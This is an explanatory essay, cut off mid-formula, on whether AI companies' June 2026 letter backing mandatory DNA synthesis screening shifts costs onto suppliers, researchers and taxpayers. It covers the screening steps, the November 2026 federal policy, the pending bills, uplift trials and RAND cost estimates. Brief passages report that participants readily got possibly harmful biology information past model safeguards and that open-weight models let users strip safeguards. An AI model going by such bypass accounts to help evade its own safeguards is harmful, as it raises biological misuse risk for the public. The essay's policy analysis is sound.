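# Do AI companies' biosecurity proposals shift costs onto others?

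## What have AI companies asked governments to do about biological weapons?

AI developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, have asked governments to adopt defenses outside the models themselves against biological weapons. Their best-known request concerns synthetic DNA. Laboratories order custom DNA and RNA, often online, from DNA suppliers, the specialist firms that make or sell it. Official texts often call these firms "providers". AI developers want the law to make them check each order and the customer before filling it, which biologists and officials call synthesis screening.

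Screening DNA orders can stop someone who has learned from a chatbot how to assemble a virus, because they still need physical material and a supplier can withhold it. Screening rules require DNA suppliers to check orders, limit where biologists can buy, and leave public agencies to write and enforce the standards. They place no new duties on AI developers, whose models may be raising the risk. Critics say this shifts the cost onto others. Defenders reply that screening orders is among the best ways to stop an attack, whoever pays for it. Judging between them requires knowing what the developers asked for, which in their main joint statement was less than the phrase "biosecurity proposals" suggests.

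### The letter of June 2026

That statement is an open letter to American lawmakers, published late on June 3, 2026. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized it, according to a reprint in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described the institute as nonpartisan and the foundation as conservative-leaning.

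The signatories of FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Meta's signatory was Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer.

Eight employees of DNA suppliers also signed, and their signatures matter more to the question of cost because the duty would fall on their companies. Four are from Twist Bioscience, including its chief executive, Emily Leproust. Three are from Ansa Biotechnologies, including its chief executive, Jason Gammack, and one is the chief technology officer of ATUM. James Diggans, one of the four from Twist, also chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which suppliers formed in 2009 to run voluntary safeguards. The scientists who signed include David Baker, who won a Nobel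 Prize in Chemistry in 2024, David Relman of Stanford, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute and Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Another signatory is Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known skeptic of the AI industry's claims.

The signatories want Congress to require DNA suppliers, and the makers of machines that synthesize DNA, to check each request for dangerous sequences and verify that the customer is legitimate before shipping anything. Suppliers would also have to keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that the screening missed. The signatories write in their letter that Congress should act "this session". They endorse no particular bill there, though Josh Wentzel, a senior fellow at one of the organizing think tanks, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he hoped Congress would now pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act,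 a Senate bill.

The signatories ask states only to consider requirements of their own, and to model them on existing federal and industry guidelines so that rules don't vary from state to state. The federal guidelines were an odd model in June 2026, because the White House had ordered the main one replaced a year earlier and had not yet produced the new text. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack credits California's bill, AB 1864, as a useful step, but he doubts that state rules can be enough, since DNA can be shipped across state lines as easily as any other parcel.

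The signatories do not ask governments to impose any duty on AI models. They do not call for tests of a model's biological knowledge before release, mention model safeguards (the refusals, filters and access limits that a developer applies to its own model), or propose that AI developers help pay for the screening that suppliers would carry out. Yet they cite AI as the reason for urgency. They note that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedure in the virologists' own specialties. They concede that the evidence about present-day danger is mixed, and base their case on how AI is developing. Quiroz-Gutierrez opened his report with the awkward fact that the chief executives want protection from a danger to which their own products have contributed.

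The letter's omission of duties on models is poor evidence that the companies oppose them. A letter signed by AI executives, people who think AI is oversold, DNA suppliers and former defense officials will keep to the one thing they all agree on, and the text presents screening as worth having whatever one thinks of AI. Still, the companies' most visible joint request would add nothing to their own legal obligations. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes that Washington raise screening in its AI talks with Beijing, presents this as an advantage because screening puts little burden on AI development and falls mainly on suppliers.

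The idea of screening DNA orders predates the AI companies' proposals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history of screening in 2002, when researchers built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote screening software for DNA suppliers in the mid-2000s, and the federal government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

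Suppliers themselves have also asked for binding rules. Gammack describes the current arrangement as largely an honor system, in which a firm that skips the checks may win the order. Firms that already screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a mandate, apart from the cost of screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this industry support as one source of screening's political momentum. She also lists regulatory capture, where the regulated firms bend the rules to their own advantage, as a risk. Both points make it harder to argue that AI companies are imposing a burden on an unwilling industry, at least for the suppliers that signed. They are much less informative about suppliers that do not screen today.

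### How synthesis screening works

In an example adapted from ChinaTalk, a researcher wants to make a protein from the smallpox virus. The virus's genetic sequence is public, so the researcher copies the part that codes for the protein and orders that DNA from a supplier.

The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, such as a piece of the smallpox genome. Most current systems look for similarity to known sequences, so they are less reliable at detecting one that someone has redesigned to look unfamiliar while keeping its function.

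The supplier also checks whether the customer and their institution are what they claim to be, and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. But the buyer may be a purchasing office ordering for a laboratory, or a reseller who passes the material on to somebody the supplier has never dealt with. Federal guidance therefore recommends that suppliers and third-party vendors verify each recipient of a sequence of concern, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

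A vaccine laboratory can have good reasons to order part of a dangerous pathogen, so when screening finds a match, human reviewers look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. In the smallpox case, they might ask what the protein is for and whether the institute knows about the work. The supplier then ships the order, holds it until the answers arrive, or refuses it. This review is the slow part of the process, and two careful suppliers could reach different decisions about the same customer.

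The federal guidance recommends that all parties keep records of transfers of sequences of concern. The signatories of the June letter also want records of synthesis orders and sequence data, even where an individual sequence would look harmless. They want these because a buyer could divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, each of which might see only an unremarkable fragment. With records from all the suppliers, investigators could compare the fragments afterwards. The signatories also expect that some people will be deterred if they know their orders can be traced.

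Last, the supplier reports a suspicious order to the authorities. If it refuses the order without reporting it, it protects only itself, because the customer can try another supplier.

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier receives an order for the finished sequence. The check has to happen at the machine instead. The federal guidance recommends that manufacturers identify sequences of concern before the machine makes them, and that they verify their customers.

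### Laboratory controls and biodefense

The debate also covers two other kinds of defense, laboratory controls and biodefense. Laboratory controls are rules on what research people may do, where, and with what equipment or materials. Biodefense is public work, including vaccines and disease surveillance, to prevent, detect and respond to biological attacks and outbreaks. Laboratory controls would put costs mostly on biologists, and biodefense would put them mostly on taxpayers, so both bear on whether AI companies' proposals shift costs onto others.

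The June letter does not call for tighter laboratory rules or a larger public budget for vaccines. Signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI are evidence that they support mandatory screening by DNA suppliers, but not that their companies want the other two measures. The omission doesn't show that the companies oppose those measures either, since a company could favor all three and put only one into a joint letter. The companies have clearly asked for a duty on DNA suppliers, but any claim that a particular company also wants biologists to accept new laboratory rules, or taxpayers to fund biodefense, has to be based on that company's own statements.

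Biosecurity specialists have publicly proposed measures beyond screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more resources for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit whose chief executive signed the June letter, is starting a program on other parts of the supply chain. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say it will begin with contract research organizations, automated laboratories, and materials such as plasmids and live pathogens. These plans are closer to laboratory controls than anything in the letter, but they don't commit any AI developer to act.

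Screening alone already reaches biologists and taxpayers to some extent, as the federal policy of November 2026 makes clear.

### The federal policy of November 2026

According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House science office announced in April 2024 that recipients of federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders, and in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), was issued on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), whose president had signed the June letter.

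NSTM-6 requires people and organizations that receive federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The rule also covers subrecipients, who get their share of the money through another grantee. Suppliers must carry out screening to sell to these customers, but they have no obligation under the policy if they sell nothing to them.

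To earn certification, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Nucleotides are the letters of the genetic code, and a gene commonly has a thousand or more, so the rule covers pieces much shorter than a gene. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

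Under this scheme, NIST writes the standards for screening and verification, and maintains both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. It will also red-team suppliers and screening systems, testing them as an adversary would. The 2024 framework had relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Drew Endy of Stanford, another signatory of the June letter, called the move to verified screening real progress, 王 reports, but pointed out that NIST must do a great deal in a short time without guaranteed funds. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to the availability of funding, which would come from taxpayers, although the companies did not request public money in their letter.

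Verified screening systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. The rules are enforced through grants, so a researcher who breaks them can lose federal funding, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

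The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. By then it will give the signatories of the June letter much of what they wanted, including checks on both sequences and customers, controls on synthesis machines, and long-lasting records. But it will not cover as much as they wanted, because it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism to enforce this. Because it is executive policy, a later administration can also revise it without asking Congress.

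### The bills in Congress

A statute could apply to every supplier in the American market. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to that effect, S. 3741, on January 29, 2026, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would put the duty to screen directly on suppliers. It would cover anyone who synthesizes nucleic acids and sells them to people in the United States, and anyone who makes and sells, or resells, synthesis equipment to them. This includes foreign firms that sell to American customers but not American firms that sell only abroad. Hopkins suggests that requiring screening for access to the American market could spread it worldwide, since foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers.

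The Commerce Department would have to issue regulations within a year of the bill's enactment. Suppliers would have to screen orders against a government list of sequences of concern and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy. The regulations would also have to provide a way to detect orders split across suppliers, which no supplier can do alone, while protecting the privacy of what suppliers submit. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals with simulated attacks. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. The Attorney General could sue individuals who violated the rules for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000.

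Cotton and Klobuchar included several provisions to limit the burden. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimate orders, and clearly harmless sequences would be exempt from the customer checks. A supplier with an ambiguous screening result could ask the government for technical help. Like NSTM-6, the bill would also allow recipients of federal money to buy only from suppliers that comply.

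The bill as introduced falls short of the June letter in one respect. The signatories wanted mandatory record-keeping, and the bill does not expressly require it. The Commerce Department might well require records in its regulations, since auditors could hardly work without them, but the bill leaves that choice to the department. The sponsors describe screening as a stopgap while the government works out a broader strategy. To inform that strategy, the bill would give the White House science office 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosecurity and biosafety and identify gaps in funding for applied biosecurity research. The bill comes no closer than this review to addressing laboratory controls or biodefense, and it provides no new rules or money for them. It never uses the words "artificial intelligence" and places no duty on AI developers.

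House members introduced H.R. 10197 on August 31, 2026, to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, shows that it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The House passed a different bill, H.R. 3029, in July 2026, as the committee responsible announced in House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. H.R. 3029 supports voluntary standards, and its summary in House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says it strengthens biosecurity "without regulation". It is the only one of these three bills to have passed a chamber, and it would not require suppliers to do anything.

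Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had passed by November 12, 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that have not become law when that Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The AI executives and their co-signatories had asked for action in the current session, but by mid-November there was only an executive policy for federally funded science and no statute.

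The European Union is at an earlier stage. In *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors*, Iraola Iribarren reported that no European law yet governed purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would, according to the article, set up an EU-wide framework for them, with customer verification and the reporting of suspicious orders.

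## What is the objection, and who makes it?

The June letter, the November policy and the Senate bill all put the work of screening on DNA suppliers and their customers, and none of them charges AI developers for any of it. The objection to the companies' proposals starts there. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. AI models raise the risk that somebody will make and use a biological weapon.
2. AI developers profit from those models.
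3. The measures that AI developers propose put duties on other people, mainly DNA suppliers, and also biologists and taxpayers.
4. Whoever creates a risk should bear the cost of preventing the harm.
5. So the developers' proposals are unfair, or inadequate, or both.

This is a reconstruction. No named critic appears to have published the whole argument, though several people have published parts of it.

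The claim that developers profit is the easiest to defend. Some may still be losing money, but they sell access to their models and use them to attract investment, and the argument only requires that they gain. The conclusion needs more care, because a proposal can be unfair without being inadequate. Congress could pass a rule that charged the wrong people and still prevented an epidemic. The premises are all about who causes a risk and who ought to pay for it, so at most they establish unfairness. To argue that the proposals are also inadequate, a critic has to add a claim about behavior, such as that developers grow careless when others pay, or that lawmakers who have passed a screening law will lose interest in regulating models.

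### Who has argued for it

Pan and Cheng (2025) come closest to making the argument under their own names. Their essay, *Unleashing AI for Peace*, appeared in the magazine *Arms Control Today* in April 2025, fourteen months before the letter. They treat the danger that AI will help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy a product. Their model is climate policy, where a carbon tax makes heavy emitters pay for damage that would otherwise fall on everyone else.

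Pan and Cheng suggest a global tax on AI developers and consumers. The amount would depend on how much a product could contribute to such weapons, so a developer could lower its bill by building in safety features or restricting access to its most dangerous models. Governments could spend the revenue on the extra monitoring and counterproliferation work needed to keep the public as safe as before. Pan and Cheng want the developer to be responsible because it knows the model best and is most able to control who uses it. They admit that the risks are still poorly understood and may be hard to measure exactly, which is a serious problem for a tax based on measuring them.

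Pan and Cheng do not discuss DNA screening, but it would fit well with one part of their scheme, under which developers could earn credit for contributing money or work to counterproliferation. By that logic, a developer that wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders could help pay for the screening. The essay therefore supports the claim that developers should bear the cost of the risk they add, but it gives no reason to think screening is the wrong defense.

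Other published criticism covers less of the argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez made only the first premise's point, that the companies helped create the danger. Quartz (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that opponents of mandatory screening say deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and compliance could burden smaller companies. Both complaints would apply even if chatbots did not exist, and a subsidy from any source would address the one about cost.

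The bluntest version of the objection comes from an unsigned web page, Everhem's *The Architecture of Bio-Risk Governance in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which describes AI laboratories' support for DNA rules as "shifting the economic and operational burden of safety outward". Because the page names no author, it is evidence of very little beyond the fact that the accusation is circulating.

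The clearest statement that screening would place little burden on AI developers comes from an essay in ChinaTalk, which counts this in screening's favor. The writer is looking for a measure that both Washington and Beijing could accept. Neither government wants to slow its own AI companies, so neither has much reason to refuse a measure that leaves those companies alone. The writer also thinks that model safeguards are easy to get around, especially in China, where many developers release open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, then run and alter them without the developer's safeguards.

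The ChinaTalk writer and the critics therefore agree about who would carry the burden. Both could also accept that screening may be easy to agree on because it spares AI developers. They disagree about whether sparing developers is acceptable in order to get a rule that might pass.

### Do AI models raise the risk?

The objection fails if AI models add nothing to the danger, because developers would then have no AI-related risk to pay for. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether uplift carries over to laboratory work.

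The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory during the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks imitated the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the procedures, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

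To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to grow cells, clone DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that AI helped at all at about 85 percent. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

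The models did badly at cloning, where participants had to choose particular DNA fragments and the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices did much better with AI on biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no AI attempted four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models.

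The two results are consistent if AI provides knowledge much more readily than practical lab skill. A person can quickly get a correct answer from a model about growing cells and still contaminate every dish. On this evidence, AI does increase people's knowledge, and it probably improves their lab work modestly, though that effect is quite uncertain.

Earlier studies suggest the same, but their designs differ too much to establish a trend. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of them. In 2024, an exercise that compared teams of mock attackers with and without AI found no significant difference, and OpenAI found at most a mild effect for GPT-4 among 50 experts and 50 students. In 2025, an Anthropic laboratory study of eight people found no evidence of uplift. But a controlled trial of two later Anthropic models found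 that participants' results improved by a factor of 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials tested help with acquiring biological weapons, and the results contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safety measures.

The studies' age is a bigger problem than their design. Hong et al. and Zhang et al. both published in February 2026, but they tested models from 2025, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. A critic can fairly say that the trial understates what a novice could do today, and a developer can reasonably answer that nobody should set a charge based on a guess. Only a new trial with current models would do much to settle the disagreement.

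The AI companies are in a weaker position than anyone else to dispute the premise that AI adds to the danger, because their executives signed a letter that relies on it. The signatories told lawmakers that there was "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. A developer can hardly ask Congress to hurry for that reason and then deny that AI adds to the danger when asked to contribute. It could consistently say that the danger lies mostly in the future and that screening has to be in place before it arrives. That would support charging developers later, or charging them little at first.

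### A problem older than AI models

Defenders of the proposals also reply that DNA suppliers would need to screen orders even if AI had never touched biology. The history supports them, since federal guidance already recommended screening in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes that guidance, which recommended that suppliers compare every stretch of 200 base pairs in an order, and the proteins it could encode, with large sequence databases.

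The signatories of the June letter make the same point. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* went further and said the letter's central thrust "actually has nothing to do with AI". That fairly describes the letter's request, but not its case for why the request is urgent.

This history weakens the objection because it shows that AI developers are not the only ones who create the risk. A supplier sells the physical material an attacker would need and profits from the sale. If whoever creates a risk should pay to prevent the harm, then suppliers bear some responsibility too, and at least one accepts this. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told *Wired*, in remarks that Quartz reprinted, that a company able to synthesize DNA should make sure people use the technology responsibly, which includes knowing what it is making and for whom.

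But AI developers still bear some responsibility despite this history. Suppose a town has always needed a flood wall, and then a company upstream paves over so many fields that the wall has to be half a meter higher. The company owes the town something for the extra half meter, but not for the whole wall. Similarly, AI developers owe at most the extra screening cost that AI has made necessary.

That extra cost is hard to isolate. The 50-nucleotide threshold in the November 2026 policy, for instance, is more demanding than checking stretches of 200 base pairs. A critic who wanted AI developers to pay for the difference would have to show that officials tightened the rule because of AI. Officials may instead have been responding to cheaper synthesis or to biologists' improved ability to join short pieces. The objection is more plausible for work that AI has plainly created, such as updating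 screening software to detect dangerous proteins that have been redesigned with AI tools so that they no longer resemble the originals.

### Fairness

The objection can rest on a claim about fairness, incentives or displacement, and each needs different evidence. The fairness claim is that the wrong party pays. Evidence that AI adds very little to the risk would refute it. So would evidence that developers already spend a comparable amount on preventing biological misuse of their own models, because they would then be sharing the burden even if no law required it.

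A lawmaker who accepted the fairness version would still have no reason to vote against screening, because the complaint is about who pays. Congress can change that by charging developers or giving suppliers grants, while leaving every screening duty as it is. The fairness version counts against the proposals themselves only if the costs are so large, or fall on people so badly placed to pay them, that having no screening would be better than screening on these terms, and none of the critics named above claims that.

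### Incentives

Some critics care less about justice than about what developers will do next. They argue that a company that does not bear the cost of a danger takes too little care to reduce it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a better filter on a model would cost its developer $10 million and reduce the expected damage from biological attacks by $50 million. The public would want the developer to install it. A developer that would bear none of the damage has no financial reason to do so, while one that would bear a fifth of it would break even.

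Suppose suppliers' screening stops half of the attacks the filter would have prevented. The filter is still worth having, since it prevents $25 million of damage for $10 million. But the developer would now have to bear at least two-fifths of that damage to recoup the cost of the filter. Good screening therefore means that a given share of liability gives the developer less incentive to filter, even though the screening makes everyone safer.

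In the same example, a fair arrangement could still leave the incentive problem unsolved. If Congress charged every developer a flat fee to fund screening, suppliers would be compensated, but a developer would pay the same fee whether or not it used the filter. Pan and Cheng's tax avoids this because a developer owes less when it makes its model safer.

Evidence that developers take adequate care for other reasons would refute the incentives version. They might fear lawsuits, new laws, losing customers, or the disgrace of having helped to cause an epidemic. The published evidence is limited and ambiguous. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This could be because companies took too little care, but it could also be because good safeguards are hard to build,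 or because developers allow most such questions since students and doctors ask them too.

On the other side, the ChinaTalk writer complains that Anthropic's safeguards send users who ask about biology to weaker models, which made the essay more annoying to research. A company that annoys legitimate users this way accepts some disadvantage to itself for the sake of safety. Neither observation shows whether developers take the right amount of care, which depends on what they spend and what they get for it.

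### Displacement

The third, political worry is that lawmakers will pass screening rules instead of rules on AI models. Lawmakers have limited time and like to be able to say they have dealt with a problem. If Congress passes a screening law with the AI companies' support, the worry goes, its members may feel they have dealt with AI and biological weapons, and the companies may encourage them to think so.

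This version makes a prediction, so it is the easiest of the three to check. It would gain support if developers began to cite suppliers' screening as a reason not to regulate models, or if sponsors dropped a bill on models once a screening bill was advancing. Steady progress on rules for both screening and models would refute it. Congress has not yet passed a screening mandate, so it is too early to observe the effect in American law.

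The limited evidence from the time of the letter leans against displacement. Gizmodo reported that, in the same week, OpenAI published a plan for federal vetting of AI models stricter than the one in a recent executive order from President Trump. A company that wanted screening to replace rules on models would have little reason to do that, though publishing a plan is easy and OpenAI's conduct on actual bills is a better test. Christine Wormuth, who signed the letter as president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also wrote the day after signing that screening should not be the only guardrail.

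The ChinaTalk essay is the best reason to take the worry seriously. It recommends screening to two governments partly because screening does not involve weakening models or slowing AI laboratories. Anyone who chose every safety measure on that basis would never regulate a model. The essay does not go that far, and describes screening as a way for the two countries to get used to acting in parallel before they attempt harder kinds of cooperation. But the harder kinds it names, sharing information about split orders and regulating benchtop synthesizers, would not restrict AI developers either.

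### Does it matter that the companies gain?

All three versions come from a suspicion about motive, since AI companies gain from a proposal that costs them little and makes them look responsible. Gizmodo's reporter wrote at the time that OpenAI's recent steps seemed aimed at associating the company and its chief executive with responsibility.

Even if the suspicion is correct, it does not make the proposal bad. A screening law would stop the same orders whether its supporters wanted to save lives or improve their reputations. Suppliers that already screen would also gain from a mandate, but few people would call that a reason to let their less careful competitors continue as they are.

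AI executives are not the only people who think screening works. If they were, their stake in it would be a good reason to doubt them, because motive matters when we have to take somebody's word for something. But the government recommended screening long before these companies had any such stake, and the signatories FAI lists include people with no obvious reason to help AI companies. Among them are Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a prominent critic of the technology industry, and Andy Weber, who once ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs.

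Self-interest is a useful guide to which parts of a proposal to examine. Interested parties seldom need to argue for a bad idea, because they can argue for a good one and leave out the part that would cost them money. The regulatory capture that Hopkins warns of is a similar problem. Among DNA suppliers, it could affect who writes the standards and which firms can afford to meet them. For AI developers, the part to examine is their missing contribution to the cost of screening. Congress could add one to a screening bill without reducing the protection, and whether it should depends largely on how much money is at stake for the suppliers.

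## What does screening cost DNA suppliers, and who ends up paying?

Most published figures on the cost of screening come from people who want it to be compulsory. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue for a federal mandate. Two of them work at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the third is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), one of the organizers of the June letter, published a field guide, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the day after the letter. Sentinel Bio staff wrote the guide, and Sentinel Bio funds screening projects. All these writers have a reason to describe screening as cheap, so their admissions about the expensive parts are stronger evidence than their general reassurance.

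### What each part costs

The software is the cheap part of screening. Hovde and colleagues list three free tools for checking an order's sequence, and commercial services that handle the whole process, including customer checks. IFP says free tools can check thousands of base pairs a second, and Hovde and colleagues think no supplier in 2026 can credibly say that sequence screening is too expensive. Neither publication gives a price for the commercial services.

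Reviewing the orders that the software flags costs more, because it takes a skilled person to tell a vaccine project from a dangerous one. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) gives the best published figure, €100 per flagged order. With help from compliance staff at screening companies, RAND predicts that suppliers will flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders once governments act. Averaged over all orders, review would therefore cost €0.50 to €4 per order.

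The same staff expected reviewers to release 95 to 99 percent of the flagged orders. A supplier would spend €10,000 reviewing a hundred flagged orders and refuse between one and five of them, and some of the refused customers would also be legitimate. The RAND researchers consider €100 per order a cautious estimate that better tools could lower.

IFP reports a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. The parts of the job that AI could do alone cost about $0.20. RAND's report mentions companies that put the cost at $20 per check. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a $14.04 check would take between 7 and 20 percent of the price of a customer's first order, and a $1.18 check less than 2 percent. Later orders would cost less to check if the supplier could rely on the first result. A researcher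 who uses three suppliers now goes through three checks, and IFP proposes a single credential that all three would accept. If the AI-assisted tools run on commercial models, some of what suppliers spend on compliance will go to AI developers.

None of these three publications gives a separate cost for keeping records. Storing sequences should cost little, since they are only text. Protecting them probably costs more, because an order can reveal what a drug company is working on and the November policy requires suppliers to keep the records for years.

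Gammack, the head of Ansa, adds that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue, but he gives no figures. According to RAND, suppliers now reject fewer than one order in 100,000. RAND expects that to rise to between 10 and 110 in 100,000, because suppliers that could face penalties for filling the wrong order will refuse more doubtful ones. It estimates that each order a supplier rejects or a customer never places would cost the EU €1,000, with a range of €100 to €3,100. Much of that loss would fall on the customer's research project, since the supplier loses only the sale, which is usually worth much less.

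Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest cost was not knowing what "good enough" screening looks like. Suppliers can't tell whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists lose staff time finding out which orders a supplier will flag and what documents will satisfy it. Hovde and colleagues did not quantify this cost, but a mandate could reduce it if the government writes clear standards.

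### The yearly total

The RAND researchers also estimated the total yearly cost of an EU law that would cover all synthetic DNA and RNA longer than 50 base pairs. The figures below are ten-year averages and include only costs beyond what suppliers and researchers already pay.

| Cost | Who pays first | Average per year (€ million) | 90 percent range (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders and customers | DNA suppliers | 270 | 30 to 870 |
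| Paperwork and purchasing procedures | Researchers and their institutions | 69 | 28 to 133 |
| Research delayed, changed, moved abroad or abandoned | Researchers and the wider economy | 310 | 10 to 1,080 |
| Inspection and enforcement | National governments | 17 | 10 to 27 |
| Central administration | European Union | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Total | | 660 | 150 to 1,710 |

Suppliers' own work makes up about two-fifths of the total cost, and government spending about 3 percent. The largest part is lost or disrupted research, which reimbursing suppliers would do little to address, whoever provided the money.

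In the RAND model, private screening costs equal roughly a fifth of the market for synthetic DNA and RNA. That is hard to reconcile with IFP's account, in which a customer check costs about a dollar and the software is free. The difference is partly because the RAND researchers also count the review of flagged orders and the paperwork inside the buyer's institution. They call their supplier figures conservative, and the top of their range is 29 times the bottom. On this evidence, screening could add anything from a few percent to about a fifth to the cost of an order.

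Hovde and colleagues cite a value of $1.60 billion for the American DNA synthesis market in 2024. If the same fifth applied, private costs would be about $320 million a year, though that estimate is rough and probably high.

### Who pays once prices adjust

A DNA supplier that is legally required to screen orders can still raise its prices to cover the cost. Economists use "cost incidence" to mean who bears a cost after prices adjust, as opposed to who has the legal duty. IFP compares screening with the $5.60 that American airline passengers pay on each one-way trip for airport security. It writes both that passengers pay this fee and that the industry absorbed it. Either could be true, depending on whether airlines lowered their fares to offset the fee.

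The answer depends on how strongly each side of the market reacts to price, which economists measure as an elasticity. A demand elasticity of 0.5 means that buyers order 0.5 percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. (Economists usually write it with a minus sign, but only the size matters here.) A supply elasticity of 2 means that suppliers offer 2 percent less when what they earn per order falls by 1 percent. For a small cost in a competitive market, the rule is:

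buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

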